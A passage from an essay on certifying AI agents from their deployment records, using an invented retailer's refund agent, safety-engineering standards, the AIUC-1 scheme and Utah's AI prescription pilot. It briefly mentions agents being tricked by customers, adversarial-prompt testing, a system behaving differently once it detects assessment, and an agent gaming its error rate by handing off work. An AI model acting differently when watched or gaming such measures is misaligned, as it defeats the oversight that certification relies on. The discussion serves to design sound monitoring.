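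The steep fall in confidence depends on the pessimistic assumption that a good system fails exactly once in 100,000 uses. If the assessor believes that the system may have no faults, more successes never lower confidence, but doubt about independence still limits how high confidence can rise. In a nuclear example, an assessor who starts out 70% confident that the system has no faults could never reach 95% confidence if their doubt about independence exceeds about 3.7%. Such a prior might be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but probably not for a language model.

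Salako and Zhao also found that a record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a perfect one. Isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in long runs, and they show that the checks can detect failures. The retailer could get some of this benefit without a real leak by occasionally staging a fake one, such as sending an invented customer's file to an outside address, to test whether its monitoring raises an alarm.

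### After the first serious failure

After a serious failure, an assessor needs to know what kind it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not in which way.

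If the monitor has never failed, ignoring the type of failure makes no difference. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignored the type of failure would require roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, while one who considered it would require about 10 trillion. If the assessor must allow for the possibility that a good monitor never makes this kind of mistake, no number would be enough, because in the worst case a single such mistake proves that the monitor is not good. These figures are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad have not calibrated them to real vehicles.

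They also discuss Popov's finding that a supposedly conservative calculation was sometimes more optimistic than one that distinguished between a car's modes of operation. They reply that the mathematical guarantee applies only to the evidence and model that the assessor uses. If the types of failure are unknown, the assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible combination and report the lowest. Their paper covers missing detail but not wrong labels, so the calculation would not correct a missed danger that someone had recorded as a success.

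The retailer should therefore record how each serious failure happened as well as how many there were. One leak may come from a misdirected email and another from a customer who tricked the agent, and fixing one problem may leave the other as likely as before.

### Showing that an agent cannot do something

The tests that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study are meant to show that an agent cannot do something dangerous, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. The earlier example of ten failed attempts at each of four steps comes from a real evaluation, in which Phuong and colleagues (2024) started two early Gemini models from a prepared position at each step of a research task called "Implement paper". Without help, both models failed all 40 attempts.

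From this record, we can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of success at each step is at most 8.8%. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is about 0.006%. The risk therefore stays within 1% for 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress, because the four successes then don't have to be consecutive.

If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. Within 169 attempts, such a run can begin at 166 different points, and 166 × 0.006% is about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs only four successes in total. The chance of getting at least four is just under 1% in ten attempts and just over 1% in 11. A computer-assisted calculation raises the 169-attempt limit to 185, which hardly changes the comparison.

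In real tasks, an agent often keeps at least some of its progress after a failure. For example, an agent that has obtained a password usually still has it after its next step fails. An assessor who isn't sure what a failure erases should use the lower limit.

Both limits also require that the agent cannot bypass the four steps, and that its chance of completing each step stays below the tested level whatever has happened before. If one hidden weakness made every step easy, multiplying the four probabilities would badly understate the risk. The prepared starting positions must also represent the situations the agent would reach by itself, which is a transport assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2024) in which estimates built from separate steps could understate how often agents completed the whole task.

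### What to certify instead

According to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". The retailer should state the modest figure its record supports, and then reduce the harm the agent can do.

A company could put an ordinary program between the agent and the customer database that releases only one customer's record per request. Suppose the agent never tried to obtain a second customer's record in any of its 2,000 requests, which shows that it tries in fewer than 0.15% of them. Suppose also that testers send the program 3,000 forbidden requests and it blocks them all, which shows that it fails on fewer than 0.1%. The agent would then obtain extra records in fewer than 1.5 of every million requests. Each of the two figures has a 5% risk of error, so the combined claim has at least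 90% confidence. Showing the same thing from the agent's record alone would take about 1.5 million requests.

The multiplication works only if the testers' requests resemble those the agent would make. A program that overlooked one kind of forbidden request would probably let every request of that kind through. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about cars, where a backup system's success depends on the situations the main system's failures create. But a short program is much easier to inspect than a language model, and testers can send it thousands of requests in an afternoon.

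The retailer can cap the loss from some kinds of harm. If the payment system limits total payouts to €5,000 a day, the agent's wrong refunds can't cost the retailer more than that in a day, as long as the limit works. The certificate then relies on the limit rather than on an estimate of how often the agent would make a disastrous payment.

A certifier can also make a claim about a shorter period. A certificate covering the agent's next few hundred requests needs much less evidence than one covering its whole deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe proposals for introducing self-driving cars in stages, starting with a small fleet and a claim that covers only a limited stretch of future driving. Each stage without an accident supports a somewhat larger claim for the next.

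The retailer's certificate could therefore include a separate paragraph on data leaks (the wording and the test are invented):

"The agent leaked no customer data in 2,000 requests. With 95% confidence, this rules out only leak rates above one in 670 requests. A separate program limits the agent to one customer's record per request. It blocked all 3,000 forbidden requests we sent it."

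## When a past record stops applying

The retailer's 2,000 requests (invented, like the rest of its case) came from one web shop over twelve weeks, and one version of the agent handled them all. Anyone who uses the certificate will do so later, perhaps in another shop. They are then making a transport assumption, which is that success rates measured in one setting also hold where the certificate is used. Checking more of the old refunds can't test this assumption, because even a perfectly measured success rate describes only the setting it came from.

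A past record can stop applying when the agent, the tasks, the surroundings or the stakes change. The agent changes if its supplier replaces the language model or someone adds a sentence to its instructions. The tasks change if the retailer starts selling concert tickets, which reweighting for case mix can't account for. The surroundings change if a new payment provider reports errors in a different format.

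A change in the stakes is easier to overlook, because the agent may still be right as often as before. Suppose the retailer starts selling furniture and the average refund rises from €30 to €600. Each wrong refund now costs about twenty times as much, so a 90% success rate may no longer be acceptable. Larger refunds also give fraudsters more reason to submit false claims, which would change the agent's tasks too.

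### A login page with three extra links

A small experiment posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 shows how small a change in the surroundings can be. An agent built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. A program then checked whether the page showed a "Logout" link, which meant the agent was logged in. In 34 of 89 runs (38%), the agent logged in correctly, clicked "Logout" and reported success.

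The failure rate varied from 10% to 60% between sessions. Most sessions had only ten runs, so chance alone would produce about that much variation, but the author took it as a sign that the rate was unstable.

The author then added three harmless links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first place to fourth. The agent succeeded in all of the next 26 runs. At a failure rate of 38%, that would happen about four times in a million, so the new layout almost certainly made the difference. According to the author, the agent still tended to click once too often, but no longer hit the "Logout" link.

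By the zero-failure formula, 26 successes in a row support a claim of at least 89% success. A certifier who had seen only the rearranged page could have made that claim in good faith, but the agent succeeded only 62% of the time on the original page.

Groq, the company that ran the model, then withdrew it from its service. The model is public, so someone could run it elsewhere, but nobody can repeat the experiment under the same conditions. The author had also planned to test a remedy but couldn't, because the other two models in the project never failed the login task. This was one person's work on one task, and it doesn't show how often agents fail in this way. But any company that rents its model from a provider could also lose access to it, and its deployment record would then describe an agent it can no longer use.

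### Components "proven in use"

Safety engineers have long had to decide when an old record covers a new use. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets manufacturers use some components not developed to the standard if a good record shows that they are "proven in use". IEC guidance from 2005, reproduced on a support page by the electronics company Omron (2025), requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If the conditions differ in any way, the manufacturer must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered faults are unlikely enough.

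The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls these requirements very demanding. At a minimum, the user needs a formal system that collects failures and separates dangerous ones from safe ones, a record of hours in use, a list of software revisions, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, is more explicit about changes. According to *Definition of COTS integration for SW and HW* (Lisner, Peikenkamp and colleagues, 2014), its first edition requires the manufacturer to analyse every change to the component's design, implementation, configuration or calibration data, and environment. The record can still count after a change, but the manufacturer has to show that it still applies. Even then, the manufacturer must test the component again as part of the new vehicle.

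The standard also requires a component to have 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident for the most critical functions, and 12 million for the least critical. A manufacturer with too few hours can claim provisional credit by meeting a limit three times as lenient. If an incident then occurs, the manufacturer must either return to the strict limit or find and eliminate the cause.

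Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, objects that "sufficiently similar", the wording in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, is too vague. His hypothetical example is a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier has to replace some auxiliary chips and demonstrates that the new ones execute every instruction exactly as the old ones did. A customer then installs the sensor in a plant that reaches 500°C for a few hours every day. Earlier plants reached that temperature only in emergencies, after which they shut down and the software restarted.

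The new chips are more sensitive to heat and sometimes report four errors at once. The third time this happens, the software runs out of space to log them and crashes. In the new plant, the software crashes about once every two weeks, although the safety target allows one dangerous failure in roughly ten years.

The supplier had enough hours, since the zero-failure formula requires only about 300,000 for this target at 95% confidence. The sensor was also working within its specification. The mistake was to assume that a record from plants where extreme heat was rare would hold in a plant where it was routine. Ladkin concludes that a record counts only if the software receives the same inputs at the same frequencies as before and the supplier can detect every failure.

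IEC later tightened its rules for software. Its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) allows the argument from a past record only for the lowest two of the four safety levels. It also warns that hidden internal states can affect how software runs even when the recorded conditions are identical. According to a standards shop's summary of the document, the earlier hardware, settings and interfaces should closely match the new ones, and the user must analyse any differences.

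### Models that change every few weeks

These rules suit components that rarely change and whose changes engineers can isolate. In Ladkin's story, the supplier repairs the part of the software that logs errors and leaves the part that processes temperatures alone. The supplier can then analyse how the two parts interact and rely on earlier proofs about the unchanged part.

When a supplier retrains a language model, numbers change throughout it, and nobody can yet show by inspecting those changes that refund calculations are unaffected. Standards for such systems are at an early stage. Alexeev (2025), writing for the consultancy Gofore, reports that the third edition of IEC 61508 makes some provision for algorithms that can give different results each time, but doesn't go into detail.

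If applied strictly, the proven-in-use rules would therefore cancel the refund agent's record whenever its model changed. Suppose the new version gets 97% of simple refunds right and the retailer wants to certify that it gets more than 90% right. The anytime-valid test needs about 82 checks on average to show this, which takes five weeks at the retailer's pace of 200 simple refunds in twelve weeks. The retailer also waits 30 days before it judges each refund, and faster checking would shorten the five weeks but not this wait. If the supplier updated the model every month, it would replace each version before the retailer could certify it.

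I think slowing updates down is better than having the certifier ignore small ones, because nobody can tell in advance which updates are small. The retailer could require its supplier to keep one version available and unchanged for as long as the certificate is valid, and to give notice before withdrawing it. The drawback is that the retailer would also have to wait for improvements. If a security fault made an update urgent, staff could approve the agent's payments until the new version had a record.

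Other changes need not cancel the whole record.

| Change | Effect on the refund agent's record |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | The retailer starts a new record |
| New instructions or tools | A new record, unless replayed cases give nearly the same results |
| New refund terms | A new record for the requests they affect |
| New payment provider | Staff approve payments until the retailer has checked a fresh sample |
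| More complex requests of a familiar kind | The success rate for each kind stands, and the retailer recalculates the overall rate |
| Larger refunds | The retailer reconsiders the threshold, and checks whether fraud has increased |

### Carrying over part of the evidence

Discarding the old record after every change wastes evidence, but keeping all of it may make a bad update look safe. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise current practice for often doing one or the other. They propose a compromise for a self-driving car that has driven safely through one winter and will now drive in the same city in summer.

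Their method is a form of the conservative Bayesian inference used earlier for rare failures. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving situations in each season, and wants to show that in summer it fails in at most one in 1,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

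After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that those 1,000 winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. The paper covers only a change of surroundings and leaves software updates to later work.

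Zhao and colleagues applied a similar method to new versions of a car's software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance required in their main example. How many miles the new version must drive to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death needed |
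|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, even though the assessor now has more evidence. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met a very strict target, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. Testing the new version from scratch with a requirement of 69 million miles would take the same strong prior belief about that version.

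The refund agent doesn't need to be nearly as reliable, so the retailer can use the weighted formula given earlier for combining a test with a record. Suppose the old version handled 194 of 200 checked simple refunds correctly, and the new version handles 45 of its first 50 correctly. The new results alone give 90%. Counting each old result as a tenth of a new one gives 92%, and counting old results in full gives 95.6%, which would largely hide a possible decline. The certifier should set and publish the discount on old results before the update. Even a discounted record can make a bad update look better than it is, so I would use that record to decide how closely to supervise the new version, and base the certificate on evidence about the new version itself.

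### Running both versions on the same cases

Replaying old requests can supply some of that evidence quickly. The retailer has the old version's payments on record, so it can give the same requests to the new version in a copy of its payment system and compare the results. This works even if the provider has withdrawn the old model, as long as the retailer kept everything the agent saw.

Suppose the retailer runs the new version on 300 randomly chosen simple refunds that the old version completed, and the two versions pay different sums in nine of them. An auditor checks those nine and finds that the new version corrected six mistakes and made three new ones. The auditor can skip the other 291, because identical payments are either both right or both wrong.

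The new version's success rate is at least the old version's rate minus the share of refunds that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. With 95% confidence, the old rate was at least 94.2%. The new version made three such mistakes in 300 cases, so, also with 95% confidence, they affect at most 2.6% of refunds. The new version therefore gets at least 91.6% of refunds right, with a combined confidence of at least 90%.

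Nine checks by hand replace the weeks of waiting that starting again would require. But the result applies only to requests and surroundings like the old ones. A system that can tell when it is being assessed may also behave differently afterwards, so the retailer should keep checking real refunds once the new version is in use.

### When to withdraw a certificate

The retailer won't know about every change. A provider may alter a model without announcing it, or customers may gradually start asking for different things. An expiry date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed, but the agent could still be incompetent for most of a six-month certificate's term. The retailer therefore needs a rule for withdrawing the certificate early.

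The retailer can run the anytime-valid test in the other direction. About 94% of the refunds the agent reports as completed are correct. Suppose the retailer wants to know if this falls to 85%. It checks a random sample of completions every week and keeps a score.

1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each wrong refund, the retailer multiplies the score by 0.15/0.06, or 2.5.
3. After each correct refund, it multiplies the score by 0.85/0.94, or about 0.904.
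4. If the score reaches 20, it suspends the certificate and investigates.

One wrong refund cancels the effect of about nine correct ones. Four wrong refunds among the first ten checks would suspend the certificate. If the agent's success rate stays at 94%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

If the success rate falls to 85%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.15 × ln(2.5) + 0.85 × ln(0.904), or about 0.052, per check. Dividing ln(20), which is about 3, by this rate gives an estimate of about 58 checks on average to detect the fall, if the count starts when the rate changes. The exact average is nearer 65, because the last wrong refund usually carries the score well past 20.

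In practice, nobody knows when the change will happen. After 200 checks at 94%, the score would typically be about 0.0004, and it would need more than 200 further checks at 85% to reach 20. The usual remedy is to raise the score back to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that earlier good results don't hide a later decline. Statisticians call this a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart.

Resetting the score also removes the 5% guarantee, because with repeated resets an agent will eventually have an unlucky run. The retailer has to choose between quick detection and few false alarms. These averages assume independent outcomes and a score of 1 when the change occurs.

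| Score that suspends the certificate | Checks needed to detect a fall to 85% | Checks between false alarms at 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 47 | About 640 |
| 100 | About 78 | About 3,600 |

If the retailer continues to check 400 refunds every twelve weeks, a limit of 20 would detect the fall in about ten days but cause a false alarm every four or five months. A limit of 100 seems better for refunds, because it would detect the fall in a little over two weeks and cause a false alarm only about once in two years. Waiting 30 days for every outcome would add a month to both delays. The retailer can avoid this by applying the rule only to wrong sums, which the payment records show at once, and counting returned payments separately.

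After an alarm, the retailer should check a fresh random sample of each kind of refund. Reusing the refunds that caused the alarm would make the agent look worse than it is, because the alarm may have come from an unlucky run. The overall success rate can also fall without any change in the agent. If complex refunds rose from 17% to about 70% of its completions, the overall rate would drop to 85% even if the agent did as well as before on each kind. In that case, the certificate for simple refunds could stand. If the fresh sample shows that the agent has become worse at simple refunds, the certifier should withdraw that certificate and start a new record once someone has dealt with the cause.

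Smaller declines take longer to detect. With a limit of 20, detecting a fall to 90% would take about 120 checks on average. The rule also wouldn't help with failures as rare as data leaks, because the sample would almost never contain one. The certificate therefore still needs its expiry date, even if the score never reaches the limit.

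## Issuing the certificate and widening the agent's permissions

The retailer's record supports a certificate for simple refunds, so someone now has to sign it. A certificate matters mainly for what it lets the agent do, such as issue refunds without an employee's approval. Several parties therefore have a reason to want a favourable result, often including the one that signs.

| Issuer | What it can observe | What it gains from a favourable result |
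|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own tests, and any logs its customers share | Sales |
| The company that uses the agent | Its own requests, payments and complaints | Lower staff costs, minus the cost of mistakes it has to make good |
| An auditor | Whatever its contract lets it inspect | Repeat business |
| An insurer | Claims, and any evidence it demands before offering cover | Premiums, minus the losses it pays |
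| A regulator | Companies' reports, complaints, and records it can compel companies to hand over | A successful programme |
| A shared registry | Ratings from many users | More users, and fees if its operator charges them |

The retailer knows its refunds best, but it doesn't bear the cost of every mistake. If the agent pays a customer €20 too little, the customer loses the money, so the retailer has little financial reason to look for the error. An outside auditor is a better choice to issue the certificate if the retailer pays the same fee whether or not the agent passes and lets the auditor draw its own sample from the raw records.

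### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC presents the scheme as a version of SOC 2 for agents. SOC 2 is a common type of audit for companies that provide services to other companies.

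Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for certification help, lists 51 requirements. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Accredited firms such as Schellman and BSI audit the company's controls once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests at least every quarter. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says the auditor also examines the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs written to make it misbehave) before it can be certified.

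AIUC-1 certification mostly combines tests with an audit of the company's procedures. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that companies keep logs so that people can investigate incidents and audit the system. Such logs could form part of a deployment record, but Zeltser describes no requirement to measure how often an agent's real work succeeds. CompliancePoint also estimates that a company with good AI governance may earn the certificate in five to ten weeks, less than the refund agent's twelve weeks of work. Based on these descriptions, the certificate is useful evidence that an agent resists manipulation, but a buyer couldn't use it to find out how often the agent calculates a voucher correctly.

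The scope of a certificate can also mislead buyers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for these details, and also for the latest quarterly test because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The most serious criticism concerns AIUC's incentives. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The company under audit chooses its own auditor. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would bear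 losses on the agents it certifies.

The strength of that reply depends on how much of the loss the insurer keeps. Suppose an insurer earns €40,000 in fees for certifying a bad agent, which then causes €100,000 in extra claims. If the insurer pays all the claims, it loses €60,000. If it has passed 80% of the claims on to other insurers, it pays only €20,000 and comes out €20,000 ahead.

Insurance also gives the issuer little reason to care about small mistakes. Underpaying a refund by €20 would normally be too small a mistake for a claim, so the insurer might never hear of it. The founders' argument works better for a data leak costing €1 million, although leaks may be so rare that a lenient insurer would make money for years before one occurred. An insurer can also respond to a bad agent by charging a higher premium instead of refusing it a certificate.

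### Autonomy certificates, reputation registries and legal duties

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a different kind of certificate, for autonomy. It would place an agent at one of five levels, depending on whether its user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

The proposal treats autonomy as a choice by the designer, separate from ability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. The retailer would therefore learn from an autonomy certificate how much supervision an agent is designed to run with, but would still need a success rate to decide whether to allow that much freedom.

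A certificate can also limit someone else's right to refuse an agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that act inside a user's account on a platform, for example to compare products or make bookings. In its economic model, if the platform can freely block such agents, users and developers invest too little in them. If it can't block them at all, developers take too little care, because other people bear part of the harm.

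Zhang and Xu propose that a platform should not be able to refuse a certified agent just because it is automated, but could still refuse an uncertified one. Their conditions include the user's authorisation, limits on how often the agent makes requests, and the ability to audit it and withdraw its access. They present their simulations only as illustrations. Their proposal would make the issuer's independence even more important, because a lenient issuer could force platforms to accept agents they had good reason to block.

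A public registry could collect experience from many companies. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where an agent's clients can post feedback. A buyer could read this feedback without the developer's permission. But a client's rating is an opinion, possibly given without anyone checking the outcome. A developer could also pose as a client to rate its own agent. If each fake transaction cost €0.10, 1,000 good ratings would cost €100. Even honest ratings may come mostly from easy work, which is weak evidence of other skills. A registry would be more useful for certification if it listed each agent's certificates, the versions they cover and any withdrawals.

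The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Their providers will also have to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. These duties should make deployment records easier to compile, but they don't set a minimum success rate. A web shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the retailer would need its contract to guarantee access to the logs.

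### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah regulators plan to give an AI agent more freedom as its record grows. Since January 2026, an agent from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't normally allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

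The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the medicine's label.
2. The agent looks for a more recent prescription in the records of Surescripts, a prescription network.
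3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines.
4. If the case fits clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician.

The agent can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Physicians' supervision decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
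|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The difference matters because the pilot includes 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so 250 patients in total would average only 1.3 per drug. Some drugs would probably leave phase one without any reviewed renewals.

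The agreement also names several performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no thresholds for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the agent must demonstrate consistent safety before it enters phase two. Outsiders can't tell how strict the state's standard is without a numerical limit like those for engine shutdowns on twin-engine airliners.

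The phases also include too few renewals to rule out low rates of serious mistakes. If physicians found none in 250 independent renewals, they could use the zero-failure formula to rule out only rates above 1.2%, or one in 84. After 1,250 renewals with none, they could rule out rates above one in 418. In phase three, physicians would never see most mistakes. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 renewals in a month and ten were dangerous. A random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance.

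### What physicians made of the agent's decisions

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. It passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest. These figures combine to an agreement rate of about 85% across all the agent's decisions.

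When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the agent in 97% of its recommended renewals. But this procedure could only raise the agent's score, because the second physician reviewed only disagreements. To find out how often the first physician approved a renewal too readily, Doctronic would also need second opinions on a random sample of approvals.

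The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about an important symptom, the reviewer might not know anything was missing. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, which would provide information the agent didn't gather.

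Agreement with physicians also doesn't measure patient outcomes. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. Slower harm is harder to notice. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warns that patients who renew medicines without a proper assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years, and they might never report a problem.

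In April 2026, the board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but the two sides later formed a joint working group. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI that practises medicine on its own should meet very high standards, and that he doubted it could meet them.

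Doctronic's founders argue that the greater danger is leaving things as they are. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they say that 125,000 people in the US die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It is reasonable to compare the agent with the care patients would otherwise get, since withholding a useful service also causes harm. But one founder attributes only about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, and after three months the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. A better test would be whether patients in the pilot spend less time without their medicine than similar patients outside it.

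Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic says it could adjust the agent to approve more of the cases it had handled too cautiously. These made up about 9% of all requests, so the agent's approval rate could rise from 72% to as much as 81%. The 91% agreement rate wouldn't apply to the extra approvals, because the agent had previously treated those cases as doubtful. The adjusted agent should therefore build a new record before physicians reduce their supervision.

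### Later pilots and self-driving cars

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. In October, the state also allowed an agent from Nolla Health to prescribe eight topical acne medicines.

Physicians will review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they are sent and prescriptions for the next 400 patients after they are sent. They will then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The review periods are shorter than Doctronic's, but Nolla's list of medicines is also shorter, and mistakes are likely to do less harm. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's.

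Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another pilot, in which an agent from August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults. HealthDay reports that August AI will need written approval from regulators before it can reduce human supervision. Requiring approval is safer than reducing supervision automatically after a certain number of patients, though regulators should publish the standard they apply.

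California also grants permission to self-driving cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. In October 2023, after a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's permits for driverless operation but let it continue testing with safety drivers. A retailer could likewise respond to an agent's serious mistake by requiring staff approval again, which would limit further harm while letting the retailer keep collecting evidence.

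### Permissions for the refund agent

The retailer can use similar stages, but it should set a pass mark in advance and apply it separately to simple and complex requests.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Checks | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work | Propose payments | Staff approve every payment | 95% confidence that it gets at least 90% of assigned requests right |
| Sampled review | Make payments within fixed limits | 200 random completions every twelve weeks | Two six-month certificates in a row without a suspension |
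| Independent work within limits | Make payments within the same limits | 100 random completions every twelve weeks | None |

Halving the checks in the final stage would save work but double the time needed to notice a decline. If the agent's success rate on completed simple refunds fell from 97% to 90%, detection would take about ten weeks instead of five. At 132 completions a week, those five extra weeks would mean about 46 more wrong refunds. The average refund is €30, so the retailer might accept that risk, but a company whose agent handled medicines probably shouldn't.

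Simple refunds now qualify for sampled review. The auditors could issue the following certificate, whose wording and numbers are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The retailer's outside auditors, who receive the same fee whatever the result |
| Agent | Version 3.2, with the language model, instructions, tools and permissions listed in the appendix |
| Work covered | Simple refund requests in the retailer's web shop, with one item, one payment and ordinary terms. This certificate does not cover complex requests. |
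| Success condition | Payment records show exactly one payment of the sum owed to the right customer, which no bank returns within 30 days. If the customer was owed nothing, they show no payment. |
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the agent correctly completes at least 90% of the simple requests assigned to it. |
| Evidence | In twelve weeks, the agent received 1,600 simple requests. It reported 1,580 as completed and handed 20 to staff. We checked 200 random completions, and 194 were correct. |
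| Payment limits | The payment system blocks any refund above €500 and total refunds above €5,000 a day. |
| Continuing audit | We check 200 random completions of simple requests every twelve weeks. |
| Suspension | We suspend this certificate if the withdrawal test for a fall from 97% to 90% reaches a score of 100, or if the agent hands over more than 5% of simple requests in any four weeks. |
| Validity | Six months, or until the agent, its tools or the refund terms change |
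| Data leaks | The agent leaked no customer data in 2,000 requests, which rules out only leak rates above one in 670. |

The certificate states 90%, rather than the 92% that would be justified if outcomes were independent, to leave some room for mistakes that occur together. If mistakes clustered more than this margin allows, the auditors would need to check more refunds before signing.

The suspension rule adapts the earlier withdrawal test to simple refunds. It would detect a fall to 90% after about 80 checks, or five weeks, and would raise a false alarm about once every four or five years. The separate limit on hand-offs is needed because the agent could otherwise avoid mistakes by passing more work to staff. During a suspension, every payment would need staff approval until the auditors had checked a fresh sample.

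### Why complex refunds stay under review

The agent got only 160 of the 200 checked complex completions right. The lower bound on its success rate is 74.8%, even before counting the 80 hand-offs against it. This is far short of the pass mark, and its good results on simple refunds can't make up the difference.

The agent can still prepare complex refunds for staff to approve. It completed 320 in twelve weeks, or about 27 a week, so checking all of them wouldn't take much staff time. The employee should work out the correct sum before seeing the agent's proposal, as in an audit, and the retailer should save the original proposal. Each review then protects a customer and adds a checked outcome to the agent's record.

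The agent might be ready for more independence on some kinds of complex refunds than on others. Suppose 60 of the 200 checked cases involved two payment cards, and the agent got 59 of those right. Taken alone, that result would give a lower bound of about 92% on its accuracy for such cases. But if the retailer noticed this group only after seeing the results, the high score might be due to luck. The retailer should define the group now and test the agent on new requests of that kind before certifying it for them.

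A better version could eventually qualify for all complex refunds. If it got 95% of them right and handed none to staff, an anytime-valid test would need about 180 reviewed cases on average to show that its success rate is above 90%. It would complete all 400 requests in twelve weeks, or about 33 a week, so collecting 180 cases would take five to six weeks, plus the 30-day wait for returned payments.

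## Whether a verified record justifies trust without an explanation

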